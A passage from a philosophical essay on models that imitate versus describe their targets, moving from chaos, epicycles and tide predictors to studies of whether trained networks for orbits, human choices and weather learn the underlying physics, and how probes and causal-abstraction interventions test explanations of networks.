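Longo also proposes a way to expose a computer that is imitating a physical system: start both again from the same conditions and see whether they repeat themselves. He illustrates it with the logistic map,

xₙ₊₁ = k xₙ (1 − xₙ)

where x stays between 0 and 1. It can describe processes in which growth meets a counteracting force. For instance, x could be the size of a population as a fraction of the largest possible one, so that more animals produce more young but also leave less food. When k is 4, the sequence is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting value soon become large. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by 0.0001.

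| Step | Start at 0.3000 | Start at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.500 |

A computer that restarts from exactly 0.3 will always get 0.554 at step 12. A person who restarts a physical system can set it to 0.3 only as accurately as their instrument can measure. If the instrument reads three decimals, the true value might be 0.3000 one time and 0.3001 the next, and by step 12 the two runs will be unrelated. Longo's physical example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. A simulation of it will repeat the same path whenever it starts from the same numbers, but the pendulum itself will soon take a different path when someone restarts it from the same readings.

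Turing had already suggested adding random numbers as a countermove. If the programmer varies the computer's starting value slightly, its runs will also differ, and an observer may find them as realistic as the pendulum's. Longo replies that the programmer has then given up modelling, because a real pendulum does not change its path in response to random numbers. He admits that a program which combines the right equations with small random changes might imitate some systems convincingly. He thinks it would still fail with turbulent water, because a random change in the middle of a calculation can break up a whirlpool in a way that no real current would. He presents this as a thesis based on experience with numerical methods, not a proof.

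The restart test is a good test for digital computers but a poor one for imitations, because a program that calculates with exactly the right equations also fails it. Longo accepts this consequence and argues in *Computer Modelling and Natural Phenomena* (2003) that carrying out continuous equations on a computer with rounded numbers changes the causal structure. On the logistic map with k at 4, a run rounded to 14 decimals and a run rounded to 15 diverge completely after about 40 steps. Rounding is also a map h, and it fails the condition for preserving structure. The numbers 0.3000 and 0.3004 both round to 0.300, but one step later they are 0.840 and 0.841, so no rule that uses only three decimals can give the correct next value for both.

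But the program seems to describe something. For the logistic map and some other chaotic systems, the shadowing lemma guarantees that if the rounding is fine enough, some exact solution of the equation stays close to the computer's run at every step. That solution usually has a slightly different starting value, so the run is a fair sample of how such a pendulum moves, though a poor forecast of one particular pendulum. Varying the starting value need not be a trick, either. Weather forecasters run the same equations from dozens of slightly different starting points because they know the present state of the atmosphere only approximately.

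Varying the precision of the starting value is a better test. On the logistic map with k at 4, a small difference doubles on average with every step. If the equation is right, setting the starting value ten times more precisely should therefore delay the divergence by about three steps, which an experimenter can check on the physical system. A program that adds noise of a fixed size at every step shows no such delay, even if its individual runs look just as realistic. This test is an intervention, since the experimenter changes something and compares the results, and it tests the proposed structure in a way that a simple restart does not.

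### Two neighbouring distinctions

Philosophers of neuroscience distinguish phenomenological models, which summarise what a system does, from mechanistic models, which describe the parts and activities responsible. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Craver's standard example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 work on the squid's giant nerve fibre, whose equations reproduce the shape and speed of the nerve impulse very well. One equation makes potassium flow through the membrane depend on the fourth power of a variable n. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted the curves, and they warned that the good fit was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind.

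Not all phenomenological models are mimicking models. Boyle's law does not mention molecules, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard it describes a gas without explaining its behaviour. But it states that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, and people can derive consequences from that relation. It is therefore an analytical model that preserves relations between measurable quantities. A long list of measured pressures and volumes would also be phenomenological, but it would not state any structure. A formula can also match a hidden structure before anyone has a good reason to say that it does, as Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium equation did. Biologists later found that the potassium channel has four similar subunits, each with its own voltage sensor.

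The other distinction comes from cognitive science and compares two systems that both carry out a process. In *Psychological Explanation* (1968), Jerry Fodor distinguished machines that are weakly equivalent to a person, which give the same outputs for the same inputs, from machines that are strongly equivalent, which also go through the same processes. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn took strong equivalence to mean using the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He proposed timing as evidence. If a program and a person use the same steps, inputs that take the program more steps should take the person more time.

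In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits and then say whether a given digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. This suggests that people check the list one item at a time, and a program that went directly to the right location in memory would not show the same pattern. But other researchers proved that searching all the items at once can also produce a steady increase, so timing rules out some explanations but does not establish which one is correct.

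The three adders are weakly equivalent if we ignore the network's extra scores. The table and the rule are clearly not strongly equivalent. An analytical model of a process can fall well short of strong equivalence, because it has to preserve only chosen properties, and it doesn't have to carry out a process at all. Turing's equations for two cells, for example, are a model even when they are only written down.

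### Epicycles, tides and a machine that talks

Epicycles are a popular example of a model that fits the data and explains nothing. In the second century Ptolemy had each planet move around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle centred near the Earth. With enough circles, such a model can match almost any repeating path as closely as one likes. A model this flexible is a mimicking model, and its users learn little about the sky from a good fit.

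Ptolemy's own system was different. The direction from the Earth to Mars depends on two motions, that of Mars around the Sun and that of the Earth around the Sun:

(Earth to Mars) = (Sun to Mars) − (Sun to Earth)

Ptolemy's large circle for Mars corresponds to the first term and his epicycle to the second. He gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 and the large circle a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The Earth's average distance from the Sun is 0.656 times that of Mars, so Ptolemy had measured the relative sizes of the two orbits without knowing it. His system preserves the structure that determines the planet's direction, although he misinterpreted its parts.

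Ptolemy's system also contained a commitment that turned out to be false. It put Venus always closer to the Earth than the Sun is, where an observer could never see it almost fully lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. Having such a commitment makes Ptolemy's system a model by Longo's definition, though a wrong one. An astronomer who had used the circles only to calculate directions, as some did, would not have had to retract anything after Galileo's observation.

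The prediction of tides mixes the two kinds. The standard method, which Kelvin's pulleys carried out mechanically, adds up a series of waves:

height(t) = A₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

The frequencies ω come from astronomy. The main lunar wave has a period of 12.42 hours and the main solar wave one of exactly 12 hours. Their heights A and timings φ depend on the shape of the coast and the sea bed, which are too complicated for a simple theory, so the forecaster fits them to a long record of the water level at that port. The frequencies alone imply that the two waves come into step every 14.8 days, which is why especially high tides occur about twice a month, even on a coast that nobody has measured. But if engineers deepen the harbour, the fitted heights may be wrong, and the formula cannot supply new ones. The method therefore describes how the Moon and the Sun drive the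 tide, but only imitates how the harbour responds. Craik was right to call the predictor a model, as long as one includes his qualification about the aspects under consideration.

The purest mimicking model is an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what has been said so far and prints the next line. It would do as well in Turing's game as its programmers would, but Block said that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

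Nobody could build this machine. If a speaker had only ten sensible choices for each of 100 successive words, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument still holds, because he wanted to show that correct behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. But the limit matters when drawing conclusions from the behaviour of real machines, because none of them can use such a table. The restart test would expose the simplest version of Block's machine, which repeats itself word for word when the conversation is repeated. Longo remarks that a person who answers the same questions on two days will give different answers whose meaning is continuous. However, the programmers could have the machine choose at random among several stored replies, and could even include conversations in which the speaker complains of having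 answered already.

### How sharp the difference is

One objection, prompted by the tide predictor, is that perhaps every model describes a little and imitates a little, so the distinction is only one of degree. Most scientific models do contain some fitted numbers, and even Newton's theory of gravity contains a constant that physicists have to measure. The exact condition for preserving structure is also too strict for most of science, and a realistic version allows a small error at each step. The acceptable error depends on the purpose and on whether the errors shrink or, as on the logistic map, grow.

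A difference of degree can still matter, and here one can usually be more specific. For the tide predictor, one can list which numbers come from astronomy and which from the record of one port, and say which changes would make each of them wrong. Whether a model preserves a particular property often has a definite answer even when whether it is "really" a description does not. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum but not which number is larger. Ptolemy's circles approximately preserve the directions of the planets but not the distance of Venus. The objection is therefore a good reason to name the property and the permitted error when calling something an analytical model, but not a reason to treat Block's table and Turing's equations as the same kind of thing.

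A more serious objection is that a machine may be able to imitate its target in every possible situation only by working in the same way. Part of this is provable. Suppose a counter receives pulses and can always show correctly how many have arrived, modulo 113, however long it runs. It must be in different internal states after 5 pulses and after 6, because the same state would show the same number. The same argument applies to every pair of different remainders, so the counter has at least 113 distinguishable states. Each pulse must also take it from a state for one remainder to a state for the next. The counter therefore preserves the structure of the task, in the sense that h(g(x)) = f(h(x)), where h gives the remainder that belongs to each internal state, g is the counter's step and f is "add 1 modulo 113".

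A general theorem about finite machines extends this result. Among all the machines with a given behaviour over input sequences of any length, one is smallest, and it is unique up to the names of its states. The reachable states of every other machine with that behaviour map onto its states in just this way. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published a related theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The title overstates the result, which is that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. A regulator that took the same action in every state would also satisfy this, but few people would call it a model.

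These results still allow a model to imitate its target without describing how it works, for two reasons. First, they require the model to share the structure of the target's behaviour, which need not be the target's mechanism. A counter made of gears and one made of transistors must both distinguish 113 remainders, but someone who knew only this could not tell which parts to repair in either. Second, the results depend on an unlimited range of inputs. On a finite range, a table can always match the target's behaviour without preserving anything else about it, as Block's machine does for conversations of up to an hour.

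The objection is stronger when storage is limited. A machine that has no room for the table must use some regularity in its target to produce so many correct answers from so few parts. It might still use a different regularity from the target's, or one that holds only over the range where people have tested it. The trained adder did have room for the table, but it must also have used some regularity, because it succeeded on pairs outside its training data. We need experiments to find out whether networks that predict planets or people learn the regularity that produces the behaviour. A programmer who knew the sky only from Ptolemy's tables could have written a program that predicted Mars's position well for years, and the program would have contained the ratio of the orbits of Earth and Mars, labelled as an epicycle.

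## What an accurate learned model shows about the thing it predicts

Like Ptolemy's tables, a trained network might contain part of the structure of what it predicts, even though nobody deliberately put it there. Researchers have looked for such structure in networks that predict the motion of planets, people's choices and the weather. They found more of it in some networks than in others, and they disagree about how to look for it.

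### Five laws of gravity

Orbits are a convenient test because physicists know the law that produces them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the bodies' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

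Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too. He found in the early 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but he could not explain why. Newton's law of gravitation supplied the explanation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned Newton's law of force or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

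A physicist who knows mechanics needs only a few measured forces to work out all the others. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of examples of a new task, and checked its predictions for the remaining cases. In one test, they used 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states. In another test, they gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

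They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. On the first sample of predictions it returned

F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

Symbolic regression produced four other formulas from four other samples, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true state of each system and had it predict the force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions on all five samples.

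The results show that the fine-tuned network's forces follow no consistent law. They don't show that the network uses five strange laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any numbers, and if the numbers follow no simple law, the formula depends on which examples happened to be in the sample. The control shows that the examples were sufficient for anything that already had the state, but the network had to extract the state from a list of positions.

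The same group's work on the board game Othello suggests that a network may instead learn only what its training task requires. They trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the networks almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned them to output the board position, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Training had rewarded the networks only for identifying possible moves, so they had lost other properties of the position that a player would care about.

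### Retraining as a measuring instrument

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe. A linear probe leaves the network's parameters fixed and computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, with the weights chosen to match a known quantity, here the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

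When Internò and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to the raw positions, the correlation was only 0.45, so much of the probe's accuracy came from the network's processing and not from the quantity being easy to compute from the inputs. They traced the damage from fine-tuning to the examples, which all had a star of the same mass. During fine-tuning, the deeper layers lost information about the planet's speed and distance but kept information about mass.

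Fine-tuning can make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. With a probe, the correlation for the explosion's internal energy was only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71 because the networks learned the answer during the test.

These results weaken the conclusion that the orbit network had learned nothing like Newton's law, but they do not establish that it had learned something like it. The probe's forces were still wrong by about 25% on average, and the formula that symbolic regression found for them contained a remainder as well as a 1/r² term. Vafa and colleagues had also pointed out that a probe can find a quantity the network never uses. An experimenter could test whether the orbit network uses the force by changing the activations so that the probe outputs a stronger force, then checking whether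 the predicted path bends more sharply towards the star.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause of the original failure to the use of bins for positions. A network that receives positions as symbols starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It has to learn this from data, and the original network had learned it only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read positions back out of its internal representation of the bins, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances between bodies, a network will struggle to learn a law that depends on distance.

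They therefore trained new networks on coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise added so that small errors would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions a network could see. On Newton's theory two are enough, if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration due to gravity, which depends only on the planet's current position. When a network was given only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When it was given 100 positions, the probe recovered the ellipse better (0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many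 points is less sensitive to noise.

In this experiment, Newton's law was harder to find in the more accurate of the two networks. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked that network, which resembled Kepler's approach.

Liu and colleagues call the network that fits an ellipse a curve-fitter and the Newtonian network a physicist. This seems to undervalue Kepler's account, since an ellipse with the Sun at one focus is a real structure of the orbit, and Newton derived the inverse-square force from Kepler's laws. The two models differ in what they imply about an intervention. If something pushes the planet, two positions recorded after the push are enough for Newton's method, while a method that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will be wrong until the positions from before the push drop out. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network will cope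 better with situations unlike its training data. Their simulations were simpler than the original ones, with a sun of fixed strength at the centre, so the force depended only on position.

Researchers can also add the physics deliberately. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained an orbit network to predict each planet's angular momentum as a side task. Its forecasts of position improved even though it did not use the side task's output to make them. For a pendulum filmed on video, running the forecast through a learned equation of motion reduced the error in the angle over 400 steps from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But they found that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity does not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable, which is another reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that the network uses what the probe finds.

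### A model of human choices

Nobody has a law of human choice to compare the network with. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments and called it a foundation model of human cognition. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 experiments. The transcripts cover more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

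Centaur was tested on participants whose data was not used in training. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the psychologists' models about 57%. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments with a changed cover story, on one with three options where the training data had two, and on logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

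Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it is a theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) says that calling it one is a category error, because Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and so at best leads to a unified model of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a cognitive system from a non-cognitive one if their outputs match. The paper also responds to two possible defences of Centaur. It says that Centaur's makers assume, without defending it, that having the right behaviour is all there is to cognition. It answers the defence that a neural network resembles a brain by saying that today's networks differ from brains in fundamental ways.

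These objections would apply even to a perfect predictor. Other critics tested how far Centaur is from being one. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it recalled up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to answer J every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, often better than the psychologists' models did. This suggests that some of its accuracy comes from regularities in the transcripts that have little to do with understanding the task.

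Sabrina Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), examined a different weakness. In the accuracy tests, Centaur was given each participant's real earlier choices and had to predict the next one. A person's earlier choices reveal a lot about the later ones, so a model can do well by continuing the pattern. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate every choice itself, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. The orbit networks have the same difficulty when they must continue from their own predictions.

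The best defence of Centaur comes from a case study in the *Nature* article. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. The researchers prompted another language model to describe the participants' strategy. Its description was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In those cases, people had followed the more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that weighs the number of good ratings together with the experts' reliability predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

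In this study, researchers used Centaur to estimate how predictable people are, and the formula was the theory. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur as it stands cannot lead to a theory of cognition because it lacks explicit mechanisms. That may be right about Centaur itself, but the study shows that a model that mimics people can help researchers find an analytical one. The study does not show that people choose the way Centaur does.

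### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Weather models provide better evidence that a network can learn how its target responds to change. Pangu-Weather is a transformer trained to forecast using data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, and it contains no equations of motion. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) expected a local disturbance to affect its forecast for the whole globe immediately, because nothing in its training prevented this. In a real atmosphere, waves and winds spread such effects at limited speeds.

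To test this they needed an atmosphere in which nothing else was happening. They started from the average state for a season, x̄, and at each step subtracted the change that the network N would make to that average state:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

If the state x starts at the average state x̄ and f is zero, x never changes. Any change is therefore the network's response to the disturbance, which the experimenter adds either to the starting state or, through f, at every step. The average state is smoother than any real day, so the network was not trained on such conditions.

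Hakim and Masanam ran four experiments:

- They warmed the tropical air by 0.1 degrees a day. Winds formed near the heating in the pattern that theorists had worked out decades earlier, and a train of waves spread into both hemispheres over 20 days.
- They placed a trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific in winter. Storms grew from it and moved east, and smaller storms appeared behind them. In summer conditions the storms were much weaker.
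- They lowered the pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere and left the air at rest. After one hour the wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second. Over the next five hours it turned clockwise until it ran almost parallel to the contours of pressure, as the Earth's rotation requires. At the equator it turned more slowly.
- They put a weak low-pressure system in the tropical Atlantic. It became a hurricane only if the pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals below normal. When they removed all moisture from the air, even a strong initial system died out.

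The third experiment is the most impressive because weather almost never produces air at rest next to a deep low. A network that had only stored typical sequences of weather maps would have had little basis for predicting what happens next. Hakim and Masanam concluded that Pangu-Weather has encoded realistic physics, but their evidence is mostly qualitative. They chose the experiments themselves, judged the results against the literature and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

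Later tests give more mixed results. In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measuring today's weather adds less warning time than the one before. The resulting limit on forecasting is what "butterfly effect" means technically. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random disturbances in its first step, and cites earlier work which found that the network's errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. The network therefore lacks the butterfly effect, even though it reproduces the large waves correctly.

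Small errors grew rapidly in several other networks, but *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) explains that this growth came from rounding in the graphics chips, and that it shrank or vanished when researchers ran the networks on ordinary processors. Anyone who disturbs a network to learn about its dynamics has to rule out such effects first.

Networks with similar forecasting skill can also respond differently to the same disturbance. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) tested five models by adding strong random noise to their starting state. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather also removed it but settled into unrealistic weather, and the noise badly disrupted the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026)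 inserted correct temperatures into four models instead and measured the effect on other variables, such as wind. Temperature and wind constrain each other in a real atmosphere, so the correction should spread. The effect was largest in Prithvi WxC, at 52.2%, and smallest in GraphCast, at 20.5%. GraphCast became unstable when they inserted correct temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere, so they had to leave out the 11 highest.

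NeuralGCM, which combines conventional physics with learned components, is also weak in the upper atmosphere. According to *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), it reproduces the effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, about as well as current physics-based models, but it does not adequately represent processes in the stratosphere.

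Rare events test whether a network has learned a rule or only the range of its data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. These versions forecast ordinary weather as well as the model trained on all the data, but could not forecast category 5 storms. A version trained with strong storms in other oceans had some success in the ocean where they had been left out. Newer models do better on storms in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use beat the leading conventional system by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But those models had strong storms in their training data, so this result is little evidence about extrapolation.

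All these experiments examine only the network's inputs and outputs. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) instead describes interventions on internal features, which are patterns of activation identified by a separate program. Some features follow the weather, but others stay at the same places on the model's grid even when the whole atmosphere is rotated by 90 degrees of longitude, so they cannot represent anything meteorological. The researchers switched off features of both kinds and concluded that a feature can affect the forecast without having a physical meaning. A network that responds like the atmosphere may therefore still compute part of its forecast through steps that have no counterpart in the atmosphere.

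### Is opacity the obstacle?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that opacity is not the main obstacle to scientists understanding the world through networks.

1. A scientist can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing all the details of how the model works. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people move house if too few of their neighbours resemble them, and separate neighbourhoods form even when everybody is fairly tolerant. The explanation is the same whatever program runs the model.
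2. The makers of a trained network also know it at a high level, since they know its task, its data and how it learned.
3. To explain something real, a model needs evidence that links it to its target.
4. So when a network gives little understanding, the main obstacle is usually the lack of such evidence, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

Emily Sullivan's "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" compares a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs with one that supposedly detects sexual orientation from faces. Both are equally opaque, but only the first can add to what people understand, because doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, while there is little evidence of what, if anything, connects a face with sexual orientation.

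The experiments support the third step. The orbit network was extremely accurate, but its accuracy did not show whether it had learned Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses or neither. The tests of Centaur support the same conclusion. Hakim and Masanam's work also shows that researchers can gather evidence for a link without examining the network's internals, as one would expect from Sullivan's view.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that her conclusion depends on what understanding means. They accept it for a weak sense of understanding but find it unexciting. If understanding means being able to explain the phenomenon, they argue that people's poor understanding of networks does limit what the networks can help them understand.

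This objection seems strongest against the second step. People who use Schelling's model may not know the program, but they do know the rule about neighbours, which explains the result. The equivalent for Pangu-Weather would be knowing the relations between pressure, wind and moisture that produce its forecasts, and knowing that it trained on 39 years of weather is no substitute for that. Hakim and Masanam could recognise the network's response to tropical heating because theorists had already explained it. If the network had produced an unfamiliar pattern, they would have had a prediction about the atmosphere but no reason for it. They recommend checking promising results with a physics-based model.

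The orbit dispute also makes opacity and link uncertainty harder to separate. Vafa and colleagues and Internò and colleagues studied networks with nearly the same design and task, but disagreed about whether the networks contained Newton's law because they used different methods to examine them. The missing evidence about the link was evidence about the network's interior, so opacity can be one cause of link uncertainty. Sullivan could still say that the link ultimately matters most, and no experiment here counts against that. Experiments also can't decide whether the weak kind of understanding should be called understanding.

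### Prediction against understanding

Chirimuuta supports her claim that better predictors give neuroscientists less understanding by comparing two ways of reading an arm movement from the activity of many neurons. The older one, which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1986, is a simple sum:

P = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Each neuron has a preferred direction C, and its weight w is the amount by which its firing rate differs from the average. The sum of the weighted directions, P, is the estimated direction of the movement. The method is easy to understand because each neuron contributes its preferred direction, and neurons that fire more contribute more. But it makes false assumptions about neurons. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues decoded arm movements more accurately with a trained network, though nobody can see at a glance how that network converts neural activity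 into estimates of movement.

Interpretability research might one day reveal how the network works. Chirimuuta argues that even if scientists could write down the network's equations, these would still be much less intelligible than the old model, because they would be non-linear and have many more terms. Her conclusion follows if the understanding that scientists get from a model depends on how intelligible the model is.

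Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, grant that more accurate models may be harder to understand, but argue that such models can still help neuroscientists understand the brain. Neuroscientists might learn more about it from a model that takes years to interpret than from one they can understand at a glance. Scientists also combine what they learn from many models and experiments, so no single model has to be simple. Like Erasmus and colleagues, Crook and Kästner distinguish lacking an explanation from having one that is hard to follow. Later analysis of a network may supply the missing explanation, which can be useful even if it is complicated.

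The study by Liu and colleagues isn't a case of Chirimuuta's trade-off, even though their more accurate network was further from Newton's law. Both networks were equally opaque, and an ellipse is no harder to understand than a force. If anything, planets are a counterexample to a general trade-off, because Newton's law is both simpler and more accurate than a long table of positions. But Chirimuuta's claim is about brains, which may have no comparable law, and none of the three sets of experiments tests whether they do.

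The Centaur case study is better evidence for Crook and Kästner's view. An opaque model helped researchers improve an easy-to-follow formula, with little loss of accuracy. But this was only one experiment, on a simple choice between two products, and is weak grounds for expecting the same result for human behaviour in general.

Crook and Kästner's argument also depends, as they say, on it being feasible to interpret the complex model. Most of the successes described here relied on knowledge that scientists will lack when they study something new. Internò and colleagues trained their probe on the true forces. Liu and colleagues knew to look for forces and ellipses, and they acknowledge that a probe's user must know what to look for. Vafa and colleagues could test only for a theory they had specified beforehand. These methods can confirm that a network has learned a known structure, but if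 a network learned an unknown law of the brain, scientists might not recognise it.

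## When an explanation is true of the network

The networks discussed so far are models of planets, people and the weather. When researchers explain a network, the network is the thing being modeled and the explanation is the model, so the explanation can also imitate the network's behavior without describing how it works.

One common kind of explanation is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to a network's outputs. LIME, for example, varies a single input many times, records the network's answers and fits a simple formula to them. The formula can indicate which parts of the input affect the answer most. But suppose a bank's network decides on loans by postcode, and people with high incomes mostly live in certain postcodes. A surrogate that uses only income could match almost every past decision, yet it would mislead a customer who expected a loan after a pay rise.

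An investigator could expose this surrogate by changing the income and keeping the postcode. But even a surrogate that passes every such test can leave the mechanism unknown. For example, the remainder rule for sums modulo 113 matches the trained adder's output on every pair, but it would also match the output of a look-up table. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an input variable and an output variable are enough to describe any behaviour as cause and effect. Neither variable corresponds to anything that happens in between.

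### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the network. They define explanatory faithfulness over a given range of inputs, for which the intermediate values sᵢ that the explanation gives for layer i should closely match that layer's activations xᵢ. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and an explanation can have it for some inputs but not others.

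They also set four conditions that an explanation has to meet to count as mechanistic:

- It is about the network itself and not the software around it. The reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer, for instance, can explain the whole system but not the network alone.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really there and not to convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows the process from input to output without gaps. A correlation isn't enough (ice cream sales rise with the temperature), and neither is a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood).
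- It is falsifiable, so some experiment could show that it is wrong.

The remainder rule fails the third condition as an explanation of the trained adder. The second condition is the hardest to apply, because nobody can tell just by looking at a list of activations that it represents a sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern has to carry information about the property, the network has to use that information, and the pattern has to be capable of misrepresenting the input. If an experimenter copies the pattern from an input that has the property into a run on one that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property.

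A probe can test only the first of these criteria. The other two require interventions.

### Swapping internal states

Checking whether an explanation is faithful also requires translating it into the network's activations, because an explanation such as "the network first adds the first two numbers" doesn't mention any. Causal abstraction, a theory of when one causal model is a simplified version of another, provides the translation and a way to test it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turns this theory into a three-stage method and illustrates it with a network that outputs the sum of three digits.

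The investigator begins by writing the explanation as an algorithm with named variables:

S = x + y

output = S + z

She then chooses a place in the network, perhaps some of the second-layer activations, and proposes that it holds S. Finally, she intervenes on the algorithm and the network in the same way and compares the results.

Suppose she runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and it answers 15. She also runs it on 1, 2 and 8 and saves the activations at the chosen place. Then she repeats the first run but replaces the activations there with the saved ones. If the place holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now add 3 to 6 and answer 9. Other proposals about what the place holds lead to other answers:

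| What the chosen place holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
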